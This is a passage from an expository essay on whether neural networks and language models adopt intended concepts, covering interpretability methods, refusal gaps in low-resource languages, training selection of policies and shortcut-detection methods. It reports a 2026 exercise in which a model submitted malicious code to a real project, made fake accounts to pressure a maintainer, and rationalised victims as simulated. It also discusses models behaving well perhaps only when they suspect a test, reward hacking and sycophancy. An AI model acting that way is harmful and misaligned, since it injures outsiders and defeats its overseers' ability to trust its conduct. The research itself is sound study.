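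| What comes from the source | Activity after the swap | If it classifies by colour | If it classifies by shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−2, 0) | no | no |
| Unit h₁ | (2, 0) | yes | yes |
| Unit h₂ | (−2, 0) | no | no |
| Colour, c | (0, 2) | yes | no |
| Shape, s | (0, −2) | no | yes |

Swapping either unit doesn't help, because each unit mixes colour with shape. To swap colour alone, one calculates c = (h₁ + h₂)/2 and s = (h₁ − h₂)/2, takes c from the source, and converts back to h₁ and h₂. The result, (0, 2), is the activity that a red circle would produce, though nobody has shown the network a red circle in this experiment. The swap creates a conflict case inside the network from two pictures that weren't conflict cases. This could be useful where conflict images are hard to make, as with the unrecognisable textures in the tests of shape bias.

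The example is easy because we know where colour and shape are. When we don't, we can use *distributed alignment search* to look for them. It rotates the activity into new coordinates, swaps some of those coordinates and rotates back. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to make the outputs after the swaps match the hypothesis as often as possible. The score is *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps in a test set for which the output matches the hypothesis.

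Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to take two pairs of items and report whether the items were equal in both pairs or in neither. The search found a perfect match with an algorithm that checks each pair separately and then compares the results. They also studied a language model that had learned to judge whether one sentence implied another. They tested whether it had an internal variable for whether one word entailed another, as "dog" entails "mammal", and again found a perfect match. On closer inspection, the matching part of the activity consisted of separate representations of the two words, so the perfect score had not shown that this part represented entailment itself. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended the method to Alpaca, a much larger language model, by also learning how many coordinates to swap.

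The search can also lead researchers to mistake a shortcut for the concept they are looking for. Suppose our network classifies by colour, and we search for its shape variable using only red triangles and green circles. The shape hypothesis predicts that after every swap the network will give the source's label. Swapping the colour direction produces that result, so the search can score 100 per cent even though it has found colour. Adding a red circle as the source for a green circle exposes the mistake, because the shape hypothesis predicts "no" and the network outputs "yes". Researchers therefore still need some inputs for which colour and shape give different labels, so that they can tell which direction represents which concept.

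### Too many explanations

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the general theory behind these swaps, partly to keep researchers from telling "just-so" stories about networks. But the theory doesn't require the mapping from a network's activity to the hypothesis to be a rotation, or even linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task, provided that:

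- it is possible to list the inputs one by one, as with texts and digital images;
- different inputs produce different activity in every layer;
- every layer has some possible activity that leads to each output;
- the network has enough room to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.

These conditions are fairly mild. The theorem holds because each input produces a distinct pattern of activity. A complex enough mapping can work as a lookup table, which identifies the input from its pattern and supplies activity that produces the output the algorithm requires. The match then comes from the mapping, so we learn nothing about the network from it.

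They also showed that this can happen in practice. The task was to complete sentences such as "Ann and Bob had a mango. Bob gave it to", where the answer is "Ann". The algorithm had one internal variable, for the order in which the names appeared. A nonlinear mapping matched it to language models whose weights were still random with 100 per cent interchange accuracy, although those models couldn't do the task.

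One reply is to allow only linear mappings. In the same experiment, linear mappings came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their scores during training roughly followed the model's accuracy. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but see no principled reason to require linearity, because networks may encode some features nonlinearly. Linear mappings also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy.

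Testing the mapping on new inputs is a better reply, because it doesn't depend on how networks encode features. Interchange accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that were not in the mapping's training data. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect mapping exists, not that one can learn it from limited data and apply it to new inputs.

Even when a network computes a simple function, several explanations of how it does so may fit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. In one that computed "exclusive or" with two hidden layers of three units, they found 85 different parts that could each do the whole computation alone. Each part could be consistently interpreted as a set of logical steps in about 536 ways on average. They also started from two algorithms and looked for matches in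 the network, finding 159 perfect ones, including some for each algorithm. Networks with more units had far more explanations. Networks that had to perform several tasks had fewer, but the ambiguity remained.

Preferring the simplest explanation was not enough to single one out. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out or to pass several kinds of test. They also consider a pragmatic view, on which an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. They accept that results from toy networks may not carry over to large ones, but they think anyone who claims this would have to show why.

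Their result poses only a limited problem for identifying the concept, because all the explanations of the "exclusive or" network agree about its outputs. They describe different ways of computing the same classification rule. The choice between explanations would matter more if two of them passed the same tests but predicted different labels for a new kind of input. If researchers could think of such an input, they could give it to the network and see which label it returns.

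### Reversed roles

Two studies from November 2026 compared internal measures with behaviour. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small language models on sequences of arbitrary symbols. With words in place of the symbols, a prompt might be "pen cup cup, hat key". The third word repeats the second, so the model should continue with "key". After "pen cup pen, hat key", it should continue with "hat".

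In part of the training data, some words appeared only in the first role (that of "pen" and "hat") and others only in the second. When every word was limited to one role, a model could recognise the pattern from the third word alone, without comparing it with the first two. Li and Webb tested the models with the roles reversed, so that relying on the associations from training would give the wrong answer.

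For their internal measure, they averaged the activity at the third word over 1,000 prompts of each pattern. They then subtracted one average from the activity on a new prompt and added the other, without changing the prompt's words. The *flip rate* is how often the model then gave the answer the other pattern required. It should be high if the model represents the pattern separately from the words.

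All the models were almost perfect on prompts like those in training, but the flip rate fell from 98 per cent when no words had fixed roles to nearly zero when all of them did. Models with a vocabulary of 100 words also did worse on the reversed prompts as more words had fixed roles in training, and failed when every word did. Models with a larger vocabulary handled the reversed prompts well however biased their training had been.

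For the small vocabulary, the internal measure agreed with behaviour on conflict cases. It did not predict that behaviour in advance, because in these experiments Li and Webb measured the flip rate on the reversed prompts. Anyone with those prompts could have looked at the model's answers instead. A harder test would be to measure the flip rate on ordinary prompts and use it to forecast accuracy on reversed ones.

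The flip rate can still reveal differences that accuracy does not. With a vocabulary of 50 words and no fixed roles, a two-layer model had a flip rate of 96 per cent when its accuracy first levelled off, while a twelve-layer model had a flip rate of zero. The larger model's flip rate rose only after about 6.5 times as much training.

### Irrelevant numbers in physics problems

Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, came closer to a real forecast. They wrote 155 families of physics problems, each with four versions that differed only in an irrelevant detail. In one family, the problem gives an object's mass and speed, mentions the floor area of the laboratory, and asks for the kinetic energy. They used a computer algebra program to check that the detail could not affect the answer.

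A model that used only the relevant quantities would give the correct answer the same probability in all four versions. Mishra and colleagues called a model *sensitive* to a family if changing the detail could reduce that probability by a factor of 1.65 or more. Qwen2.5-7B was sensitive to 70 of 140 families, and Llama-3.1-8B to 32. Qwen answered correctly at every floor area, but raising the area from 10 to 80 square metres reduced the probability of the correct answer by a factor of 2.8. The largest effects tended to come from irrelevant numbers that nearly matched the answer.

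They then trained a linear probe to predict sensitivity from Qwen's internal activity at the end of the prompt, before the model began to answer. They tested the probe on families left out of its training and compared it with other predictors.

| Predictor of sensitivity | AUC |
|---|---|
| Probe trained to predict whether Qwen's answer is correct | 0.766 |
| Probe trained to predict sensitivity | 0.760 |
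| Qwen's uncertainty about its next word | 0.727 |
| Words in the prompt | 0.651 |
| A language model asked to judge | 0.480 |

The probe predicted behaviour, but not clearly better than Qwen's uncertainty, which anyone can calculate from the output. The difference was 0.033, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.074 to 0.141. It's unclear how far the probe generalises. Its AUC was 0.750 when the researchers held out a whole area of physics, but shuffled labels gave 0.734 on average. On 15 families written later, a similar probe scored 0.820, though much of this came from telling two types of problem apart. It scored only 0.67 within one type and 0.69 within the other.

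The researchers also looked for the cause in Qwen's *attention heads*, components that carry information from one word's position to another's. In 20 families to which Qwen was strongly sensitive, they disabled four heads in one layer. On a scale where 1 means that the loss of confidence disappeared, the average effect was 1.87, compared with 0.02 for random changes of the same size. One of the four heads accounted for nearly all of the effect. Accuracy on 40 other families hardly changed. This is good evidence that the heads contribute to the sensitivity.

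But a score well above 1 is an overcorrection. With the heads knocked out, Qwen tended to be more confident when the misleading number was present, so the number still affected its output. The probe's direction had a weaker effect. When the researchers added it to Qwen's activity on 30 previously stable families, only 37 per cent became sensitive, even at twice the normal strength. The same procedure found no reliable effect in Llama or in a third model. The researchers could select the 20 families only because they had already varied the irrelevant numbers and seen Qwen's confidence fall.

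## If a language model can explain a concept, does it act on it?

Finding out whether Qwen used an irrelevant number took hundreds of physics problems. People can also test a language model much more quickly by asking it about a case in plain words. In 2024, Alex Turner asked one about the molecular smileys from the dispute between Hibbard and Yudkowsky, and its answer matched people's judgment.

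### Turner's smiley test

In a comment on *Magical Categories*, Turner quoted the passage about "smile" being an unnatural category and bet that a language model would classify a molecular smiley correctly. When he tested one, it did, and he thought this was evidence against Yudkowsky's pessimism about inductive bias.

One objection in the thread was that training had rewarded the model for answers that human raters score highly. A system that aimed only at high scores would also answer that smileys don't count, so Yudkowsky would have predicted the same result. Someone replied that "answers that raters score highly" is itself a complicated human category, which training had conveyed through a limited set of examples. If Yudkowsky was right that examples convey such categories badly, the model should have learned some other category that fits the same ratings, and should behave oddly in new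 situations, like Sydney, the erratic early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot.

The best answer to this was that working out what raters like takes ability, which Yudkowsky always expected a superintelligence to have. He doubted that its builders could get it to pursue the category they had in mind, even if it understood that category. Another commenter pointed out that the original objection assumes that language models pursue high scores at all, an assumption Turner has argued against at length.

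The essay described the real problem as "one of communication", and Turner is right that language models have learned many category boundaries from ordinary text without anyone writing labels for them. But his test is weaker than it looks. People had been discussing molecular smileys on public web pages since 2006, so the model may have read the answer. The test also only required the model to produce text. A correct answer is evidence that the model can predict people's labels, but something else could still determine how it acts.

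### Describing, labelling and acting

A model may be able to describe a concept, label cases by it when asked, or act on it unasked. Here h(x) is the label a model gives situation x when asked, and a(x) is what it does in x while working on something else. Turner measured h for a single x. The concept "harmful" governs a model's conduct only if a(x) depends on that concept, so that the model holds back in the situations it would label harmful and goes ahead in the others.

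Nothing guarantees that h and a will match, because the question is part of the input. When someone asks a model about harm, the prompt contains the word "harm", which may not appear in the prompt when the model is halfway through a programming task.

The vision-language models that Gavrikov and colleagues tested could state the printed-word rule but seldom followed it when labelling new pictures. To compare a model's labels with its conduct, researchers need conduct they can score. Refusals are convenient because developers train models to turn down harmful requests and answer harmless ones.

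### Refusals in less common languages

Language models refuse harmful requests less reliably in languages that are rare on the web. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) measured this in three fairly small open models and 23 languages. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages.

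| Language's share of the archive | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|
| Above 1 per cent | 87.9 per cent |
| 0.1 to 1 per cent | 78.9 per cent |
| Below 0.1 per cent | 43.9 per cent |

In the rarest languages, the models were mostly letting harmful requests through. They refused only 9.8 per cent of harmless requests, so their refusals had not become unreliable in general.

A model that answers a harmful request may have failed to recognise it as harmful, or may have recognised it without acting on that. To look for signs of recognition, Aziz and colleagues averaged each model's internal activity at the end of harmful prompts and at the end of harmless ones, using only the common languages. Let v be the direction from the harmless average to the harmful one. Each prompt x then gets a score

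s(x) = φ(x) · v

This score still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones in the rarer languages, usually with an AUC above 0.85, even in some languages where the models seldom refused. But harmful prompts scored lower on average in the rarer languages than in common ones.

A drop of that kind doesn't change the AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose harmless prompts score 0 on average and harmful ones 4, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the model refuses anything above 2. It refuses 98 per cent of the harmful prompts. If every score falls by 2, it refuses only half of them, but the AUC is 0.998 in both cases.

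To test this explanation, the researchers raised the scores. Refusals recovered in many of the rarer languages, which needed a larger increase than the common ones, though the models still answered some harmful prompts. The researchers then reset the threshold for each language using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in that language. This widened the gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests from about 34 percentage points to 54.5.

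The paper's title is a little too strong, since a score that falls too low could also be described as a weakened representation. The direction v may also not represent harmfulness alone. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues used the same construction to find a direction that affects refusal. In common languages the models refuse most harmful prompts and few harmless ones, so the difference between the averages could reflect harmfulness, the coming refusal, or both. Aziz and colleagues cite 2025 work by Lee and colleagues that found harmfulness and refusal separable. The rarer languages help distinguish them, because there the score remains informative about prompts that the model goes on to answer.

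### An attack that the model called harmful

A refusal takes one step, but models now carry out tasks with hundreds of steps, and a judgment about harm may have to affect any of them. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a cybersecurity exercise in which models had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and the models included Anthropic's Mythos 5 with its usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

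In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the attempt did no real-world harm.

During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to its targets as "personas", as if they had been invented for the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this mistake explained the attack. They returned to the point just before the model submitted the code and edited the summary of its work so far, which it relies on in long tasks. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they either asked the model about the situation or let it continue, with a simulator responding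 to its actions so that nobody was at risk.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But its conduct didn't change, and with all 16 additions it still attacked in every observed run.

They then added a section to the summary that explicitly ruled out attacking, and the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs, which is a lot after such a plain instruction. But the other 22 runs suggest that a prohibition could affect the model's actions, while facts about the victim affected only its answers.

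Six of the seven models the researchers compared often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question, and the gap was clear in just three models when the question was only whether the maintainer was real.

Part of the explanation may be that the models often didn't consider harm to real people. Among the runs in which a model attacked, its written reasoning did so in only 11 to 57 per cent, depending on the model. When the reasoning did mention harm, it often added that the target was simulated. Mythos 5, for example, inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although a human who used such an assistant would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument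 about the maintainer, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and they call this "motivated reasoning".

Anthropic describes another, similar incident in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository for Python software. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. A model that reasons this way can have an accurate concept of harm and never apply it, because it has classified the victim as simulated and therefore impossible to harm.

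To see how common such attacks were, Järviniemi and colleagues wrote 100 simulated exercises and ran eight models on them. The table gives the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not go through with an attack, the main reason it gave in its written reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not going through with it |
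|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but only Opus 5.5 seems to have earned it by applying the concept. GPT-5.5 might well attack if attacking were easier. (GPT-6 Astra's score is hard to interpret, because in 89 per cent of runs its reasoning stated that the results of its actions were fabricated.)

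All of this evidence comes from cybersecurity exercises, and much of it depends on taking the models' written reasoning at face value. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's safety training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they had no access to the details of that training. This could happen if most of the training examples were short conversations, which would fit both the rule "avoid harm" and the rule "avoid harm when the conversation is about harm".

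### Training selects a policy

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a small model in which they could observe which rule of this kind training produced. They started with a one-billion-parameter model and 375 multiple-choice questions, each in two versions headed "Distribution: A" and "Distribution: B". They fine-tuned the model on answers from two made-up characters. Alice answers correctly under heading A and refuses under heading B, while Bob does the reverse. The fine-tuned model answered as each character about half the time.

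Then they trained the model only on questions under heading A, rewarding correct answers regardless of the name. The model soon answered as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 per cent under heading A but fell from 40 per cent to zero under heading B, because Alice refuses to answer there. Training under heading B instead made the model answer as Bob and had the opposite effect on accuracy. The questions were the same under both headings, so the model had not lost the ability to answer them.

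A short calculation shows what determines the choice. Let w_i be the chance that the model follows policy i, and r_i the average reward that policy earns in training. The average reward of the whole mixture is J = Σ w_i r_i. Each weight comes from an adjustable number η_i:

w_i = e^(η_i) / Σ e^(η_j)

Gradient ascent on J then changes each number at the rate

w_i · (r_i − J)

A policy that earns more than the average reward gains weight, and it gains faster if it already has more. Suppose three policies start with weights of 40, 30 and 30 per cent, and the first two earn a reward of 1 while the third earns nothing. By the time the third has fallen to 1 per cent, the first has about 71 per cent and the second 28 per cent. The first two earned the same reward throughout, so the first pulled ahead only because it started with more weight. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that, in their idealised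 mixture, policies that earn less than the best eventually lose all their weight, and initial differences among equally good policies grow.

If all the policies earn the same reward, r_i − J is zero for each, so the weights don't change. In this idealised case, a model trained on perfectly ambiguous examples keeps whatever preference it already had among the policies.

Retraining the model on newer tasks doesn't necessarily help. In another experiment the headings were years, and the researchers constructed policies that did well up to a certain year and badly afterwards. Training on tasks from 2025 improved performance on those tasks but not on tasks from 2026 or 2027. Further training on tasks from 2026 fixed performance on those tasks but didn't change performance on tasks from 2027.

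The setup is artificial, as the researchers say. They put the unwanted policies into the model themselves and labelled every situation with a heading. Real models may not contain such neatly separated policies, but they often distinguish a test from real use, and that distinction could work much as the headings did.

### Changing the lesson without changing the examples

If what a model learns from a fixed set of examples depends on its existing preferences, engineers may be able to change what it learns by changing those preferences first. This matters because fine-tuning a model on bad examples from one narrow area, such as reckless medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called *emergent misalignment*.

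In *inoculation prompting*, developers add a request for the bad behaviour to the training examples, then leave it out when people use the model. Examples of reckless advice would normally teach the model to give reckless advice. When the request is added, they also fit the rule "give reckless advice when told to". The model may largely follow that rule already, so training has less to change. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 that the method reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent in a model that had learned to exploit flaws in how its tasks were scored.

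The method works only if the instruction produces the behaviour. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) replaced the instruction with an adapter, a small set of extra weights, trained to produce the unwanted trait. They attached it to the model and froze it, trained a second adapter on the real examples, and then removed the first. Because the first adapter already produced the trait during this training, training pushed the second one less towards it.

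In one test, all the training answers were in French, written in a cipher that the model couldn't produce on request. The researchers wanted the model to learn to answer in French but not to use the cipher. Ordinary fine-tuning began to teach it the cipher, and inoculation prompting did not prevent this. When the discarded adapter supplied the cipher, the model learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher, although it had never seen an ordinary French word during this training.

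Across nine such setups, the adapters gave the best average trade-off between keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one. The confidence intervals were wide, so it's unclear how much better the adapters are than the alternatives. Stronger suppression usually came with some loss of the wanted trait.

Riché and colleagues also confirmed that inoculation prompting tends to make the trait conditional instead of removing it, and that prompts that merely resemble the training instruction can bring the trait back. That is what one would expect if training had selected the rule "behave badly when told to" and the model had classified some prompts as telling it to when they did not. These effects were fewer and weaker with the simplest kind of adapter.

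### How far does a trained behaviour spread?

Reckless answers to medical questions fit the narrow rule "give unsafe medical advice" and the broad rule "give unsafe advice". In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) measured how far models move towards the broad one. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one subject, then measured how often the models gave such answers in that subject and in others. (A sycophantic answer flatters the user or agrees too readily.)

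For each pair of subjects, the rates followed roughly

Φ⁻¹(p_other) = α + β · Φ⁻¹(p_trained)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, as in the earlier finding that models' accuracies on two test sets often fall along a line. If α were −1 and β were 0.6, for instance, a model that gave unsafe answers to half the medical questions would do so for 16 per cent of questions in the other subject. At 90 per cent on medical questions, the figure would be 41 per cent.

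One line fitted all five models fairly well, although they came from different families. For medical and do-it-yourself advice, it explained 97 per cent of the variation. Predictions were less accurate for a model left out of the fit. They explained a median of 94 per cent of the variation for sycophancy but 67 per cent for unsafe advice, and for one pair of subjects, one model's unsafe answers spread much less than the line predicted.

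Changing the learning rate, the weight decay or the length of training mostly moved models along the line. Using these settings to stop unsafe advice from spreading would therefore also weaken what the model learned in the original subject. Choosing which layers to train changed the slope of the line. The slope between medical and do-it-yourself advice was 0.37 when training changed only the last three layers, compared with 0.63 when it changed only the first three. So once the model had learned the behaviour well, the same examples could produce a narrower or a broader rule at the same rate of unsafe medical answers.

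This control did not work for sycophancy. Models that learned to flatter people about legal questions did so about as often on other subjects, whichever layers the researchers trained. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that sycophancy generalises more easily.

### Human concepts are easy to select

These results also partly support Turner. A model that learned from unsafe medical answers could have adopted any of a huge number of rules for other subjects. Five models of different designs all moved towards giving unsafe advice, a category people recognise and have words for. The researchers only measured traits they had named beforehand, so they would have missed a less familiar rule. Even so, this consistency would be surprising if models had no bias towards human concepts.

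That bias probably comes from pretraining. RoBERTa needed far more text to favor grammatical rules than to be able to use them, and today's leading models have been trained on much more text than RoBERTa was. Training on human writing gives human concepts a large initial weight in the mixture, so a few examples can be enough to select one.

The concepts also carry over to new cases. Aziz and colleagues tested their harmfulness classifiers on two safety benchmarks not used in training, using at most one example to adjust each classifier's threshold. The best classifier for one model, Gemma, averaged 93 per cent accuracy across harmful and harmless prompts on one benchmark and 90 per cent on the other. A similar classifier for Llama averaged 77 and 71 per cent. All three models are far smaller than the leading ones. In the AISI experiments, which used leading models, every model in the comparison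 consistently answered that the attack would cause harm once it had enough information about the maintainer.

The main doubt now is whether language models act on concepts such as harm, not whether they can apply them when asked. Human writing describes many people who can explain exactly why something is wrong and do it anyway. Pretraining therefore makes that pattern easy to select, as well as the one developers want, in which the model acts on what it can explain. Developers can't tell the two patterns apart by only asking the model questions.

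The newer Claude models are the best evidence that training can close the gap between explaining a concept and acting on it. Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 almost never tried to deliver malicious code, and they usually cited scope or harm in their reasoning. But they also mentioned that they might be in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from this. The models may have learned to avoid harming outsiders, or to avoid it only when someone might be checking, and these rules would lead to different behaviour only in situations that a model takes to be real.

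## What evidence would show that a model has adopted the intended concept?

An observation favours one rule over another only if it is more likely under that rule, and a short calculation gives the strength of the evidence. If the newer Claude models classified every run as a test, they would avoid harm under either rule, so more runs without harm would not show whether they avoid it always or only when someone might be checking.

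### How much one answer is worth

The *likelihood ratio* of an observation is its probability under one rule divided by its probability under another. Multiplying the prior odds of the first rule against the second by this ratio gives the updated odds. Suppose a model follows either the intended rule or a shortcut, and departs from that rule 5 per cent of the time.

| Correct answer to | Probability under the intended rule | Probability under the shortcut | Likelihood ratio |
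|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary held-out item | 95% | 95% | 1 |
| A conflict case | 95% | 5% | 19 |

Even a million ordinary items would not change the odds between the intended rule and the shortcut, because both rules give the same answers on them. One correct answer to a conflict case would multiply the odds in favour of the intended rule by 19, and a wrong answer would divide them by 19. Someone who initially thought the shortcut ten times as likely should therefore favour the intended rule by 19 to 10 after one correct answer.

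A second correct answer would raise the ratio to 19 × 19 = 361 if the two answers were independent, but answers to similar cases seldom are. Suppose that 5 per cent of the networks that sort by colour have also learned, as an exception, to answer "no" to red circles, and so get every red circle right. If networks that sort by shape also get every red circle right, the ratio in favour of shape is 20 whether a network is tested on one red circle or a thousand.

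Testing a model on red circles also can't distinguish between rules that classify them the same way. In the world of four pictures, the rule "shape" and the rule "both red and a triangle" reject every red circle, so only a green triangle can distinguish them. Similarly, some of the hundred BERTs handled swapped subjects and objects correctly more than half the time, but all of them failed on passives.

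The same limit applies to training data. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) considers a learner trained on data from several sources, where γ measures how differently the sources disturb the shortcut. If γ is zero, even unlimited data may not identify the right features. If the sources vary in enough directions, the learner can recover the right features. In one structured case, the number of examples it needs is proportional to 1/γ², so doubling γ would cut that number to a quarter.

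### Small edits that change the answer

Conflict cases are easy to write for a known shortcut. When the shortcut is unknown, one option is to make the smallest edit to an input that changes its correct label. Any rule that depends only on features the edit didn't change will give both versions the same label, so it must get one of them wrong.

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), Gardner, Basmova and colleagues applied this idea to ten language datasets. A *contrast set* is a group of inputs close to one test example, usually with different labels. Experts on each dataset wrote the edits by hand, without checking them against a model's answers, so that the sets would not reflect one model's quirks. A model is *consistent* on a set if it gets the original and every edited version right.

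The table gives results for the four datasets on which the researchers also tested themselves. The scores are out of 100, and the measure differs between tasks.

| Task | Model, original test | Model, edited versions | Model, consistency | People, edited versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 93.9 |
| Does an argument support a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 90.3 |
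| Who or what does a passage refer to? | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 88.4 |
| What does a passage imply about a new situation? | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 73.0 |

People did almost as well on the edited versions as on the originals in three of the tasks, and about seven points worse in another, so the edits had not made the questions much harder. The models tested are from 2020, and current ones would probably do much better.

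Consistency was most revealing for a parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning "with" belongs to "talks". In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". The parser scored 64.7 per cent on the original sentences and 46.0 per cent on the edited ones. If its errors had been independent, it would have got both versions right about 30 per cent of the time, but it did so only 17.3 per cent of the time. Gardner and colleagues concluded that its choice nearly always depended on the words before the phrase and not on the phrase itself.

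An edit can introduce a new shortcut. If experts often turn a positive review into a negative one by adding "fails", a model that relies on that word will pass the test. Gardner and colleagues left contrast sets out of the training data because a model could learn such patterns from them.

### Training models to disagree

Experts may also overlook a difference that a network uses. *Diversification* methods search for rival rules automatically by training several models that all fit the labels but classify other inputs differently.

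Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, give the example of a classifier trained on cows on grass and camels on sand. It could classify by animal or by background, and one labelled picture of a cow in a desert would show which rule people wanted. Their method, DivDis, needs labelled training data and a set of unlabelled inputs that includes some conflict cases. It trains a network with several last layers, or *heads*, f₁, f₂ and so on, to minimise

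Σ L(f_i) + λ₁ Σ I(f_i, f_j) + λ₂ Σ R(f_i)

The first term is each head's error on the labelled data. The second is the *mutual information* between each pair of heads on the unlabelled data, which is how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. The third penalizes a head for giving nearly every input the same label. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance the three terms. People then label a few of the inputs on which the heads disagree most, and keep the head that does best on them.

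The four pictures show what the second term rewards. Suppose one head has learned to sort by colour. The table gives the mutual information, in bits, between that head and a second head for each of four rules that fit the training labels.

| Second head's rule | All four pictures equally common | Only the two conflict cases |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1 | 1 |
| Shape | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0.31 | 0 |
| Either | 0.31 | 0 |

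If all four pictures are equally common, the second term favours the shape rule. But if the unlabelled pictures are all conflict cases, the shape rule always gives the opposite answer to the colour rule. Each answer then determines the other, so the second term penalises the shape rule as heavily as it would a copy of the colour rule.

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, proposed a method called D-BAT that suits that second situation. It trains one model in the ordinary way, then trains another to fit the same labels while minimising

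A = −log[p₁(yes)·p₂(no) + p₁(no)·p₂(yes)]

on the unlabelled inputs, where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' probabilities. This is zero when the models confidently disagree, as colour and shape do on every conflict case.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on Waterbirds after removing every training picture with a bird on the wrong background. An ensemble of two ordinary networks had a worst-group accuracy of 34.8 per cent, and using a few labels to choose the better network raised this only to 36.0 per cent. DivDis reached 82.4 per cent. With four labels from the new data, DivDis also did better than an ordinary network whose last layer was refitted with 128 labels. Choosing between rules took very few labels once training had produced a good candidate.

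But DivDis depends on the unlabelled data it is given. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) varied how often the shortcut was right in the unlabelled data. D-BAT did best when the shortcut was always wrong, and DivDis when it was right half the time. At other rates, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. The network design also mattered. With the same training data, they could choose unlabelled data that made one design succeed and another do no better than guessing, or the reverse. Training more than two models gave no meaningful improvement. So a diversification method also has an inductive bias, and may never produce the intended rule as a candidate.

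*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) relaxed the assumption about the data. Its method, ACE, requires the models to disagree only on a chosen share of the unlabelled inputs, the ones they already disagree on most. Across six datasets, ACE did best when that share was close to the real frequency of conflict cases or somewhat below it, and did badly when the share was too high. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that the models can also learn to disagree over something irrelevant.

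Another test of ACE used a problem where the shortcut is to rely on a set of sensors. The sensors are always accurate in the training data, so "the outcome is good" and "the sensors indicate a good outcome" fit that data equally well. Outside the training data, an agent may have tampered with the sensors. On one of two datasets, ACE came within one percentage point of the best method at separating real successes from faked ones. On the other, it did worse than that method but better than the baselines.

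Later work instead uses several hypotheses to improve accuracy. Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, studied networks that adjust themselves to new, unlabelled pictures by making their own predictions more confident. Five runs that differed only in the random seed became almost equally confident, but their accuracy ranged from 32.9 to 45.1 per cent. Adjusting several diverse copies and averaging their predictions typically raised accuracy by one to four points, but averaging doesn't identify which copy has the intended rule.

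Other recent methods start from the data or from the model's representation. *UNMASK* (2026) looks for attributes of texts that predict the label, then tests which of them a classifier relies on, since it may use only some. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (2026) compares several representations of the same examples, because a bias that is hard to see in the model's own representation may be clearer in another. Correcting a known shortcut usually takes more labels. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), all but one of the correction methods required knowing which examples contained the shortcut.

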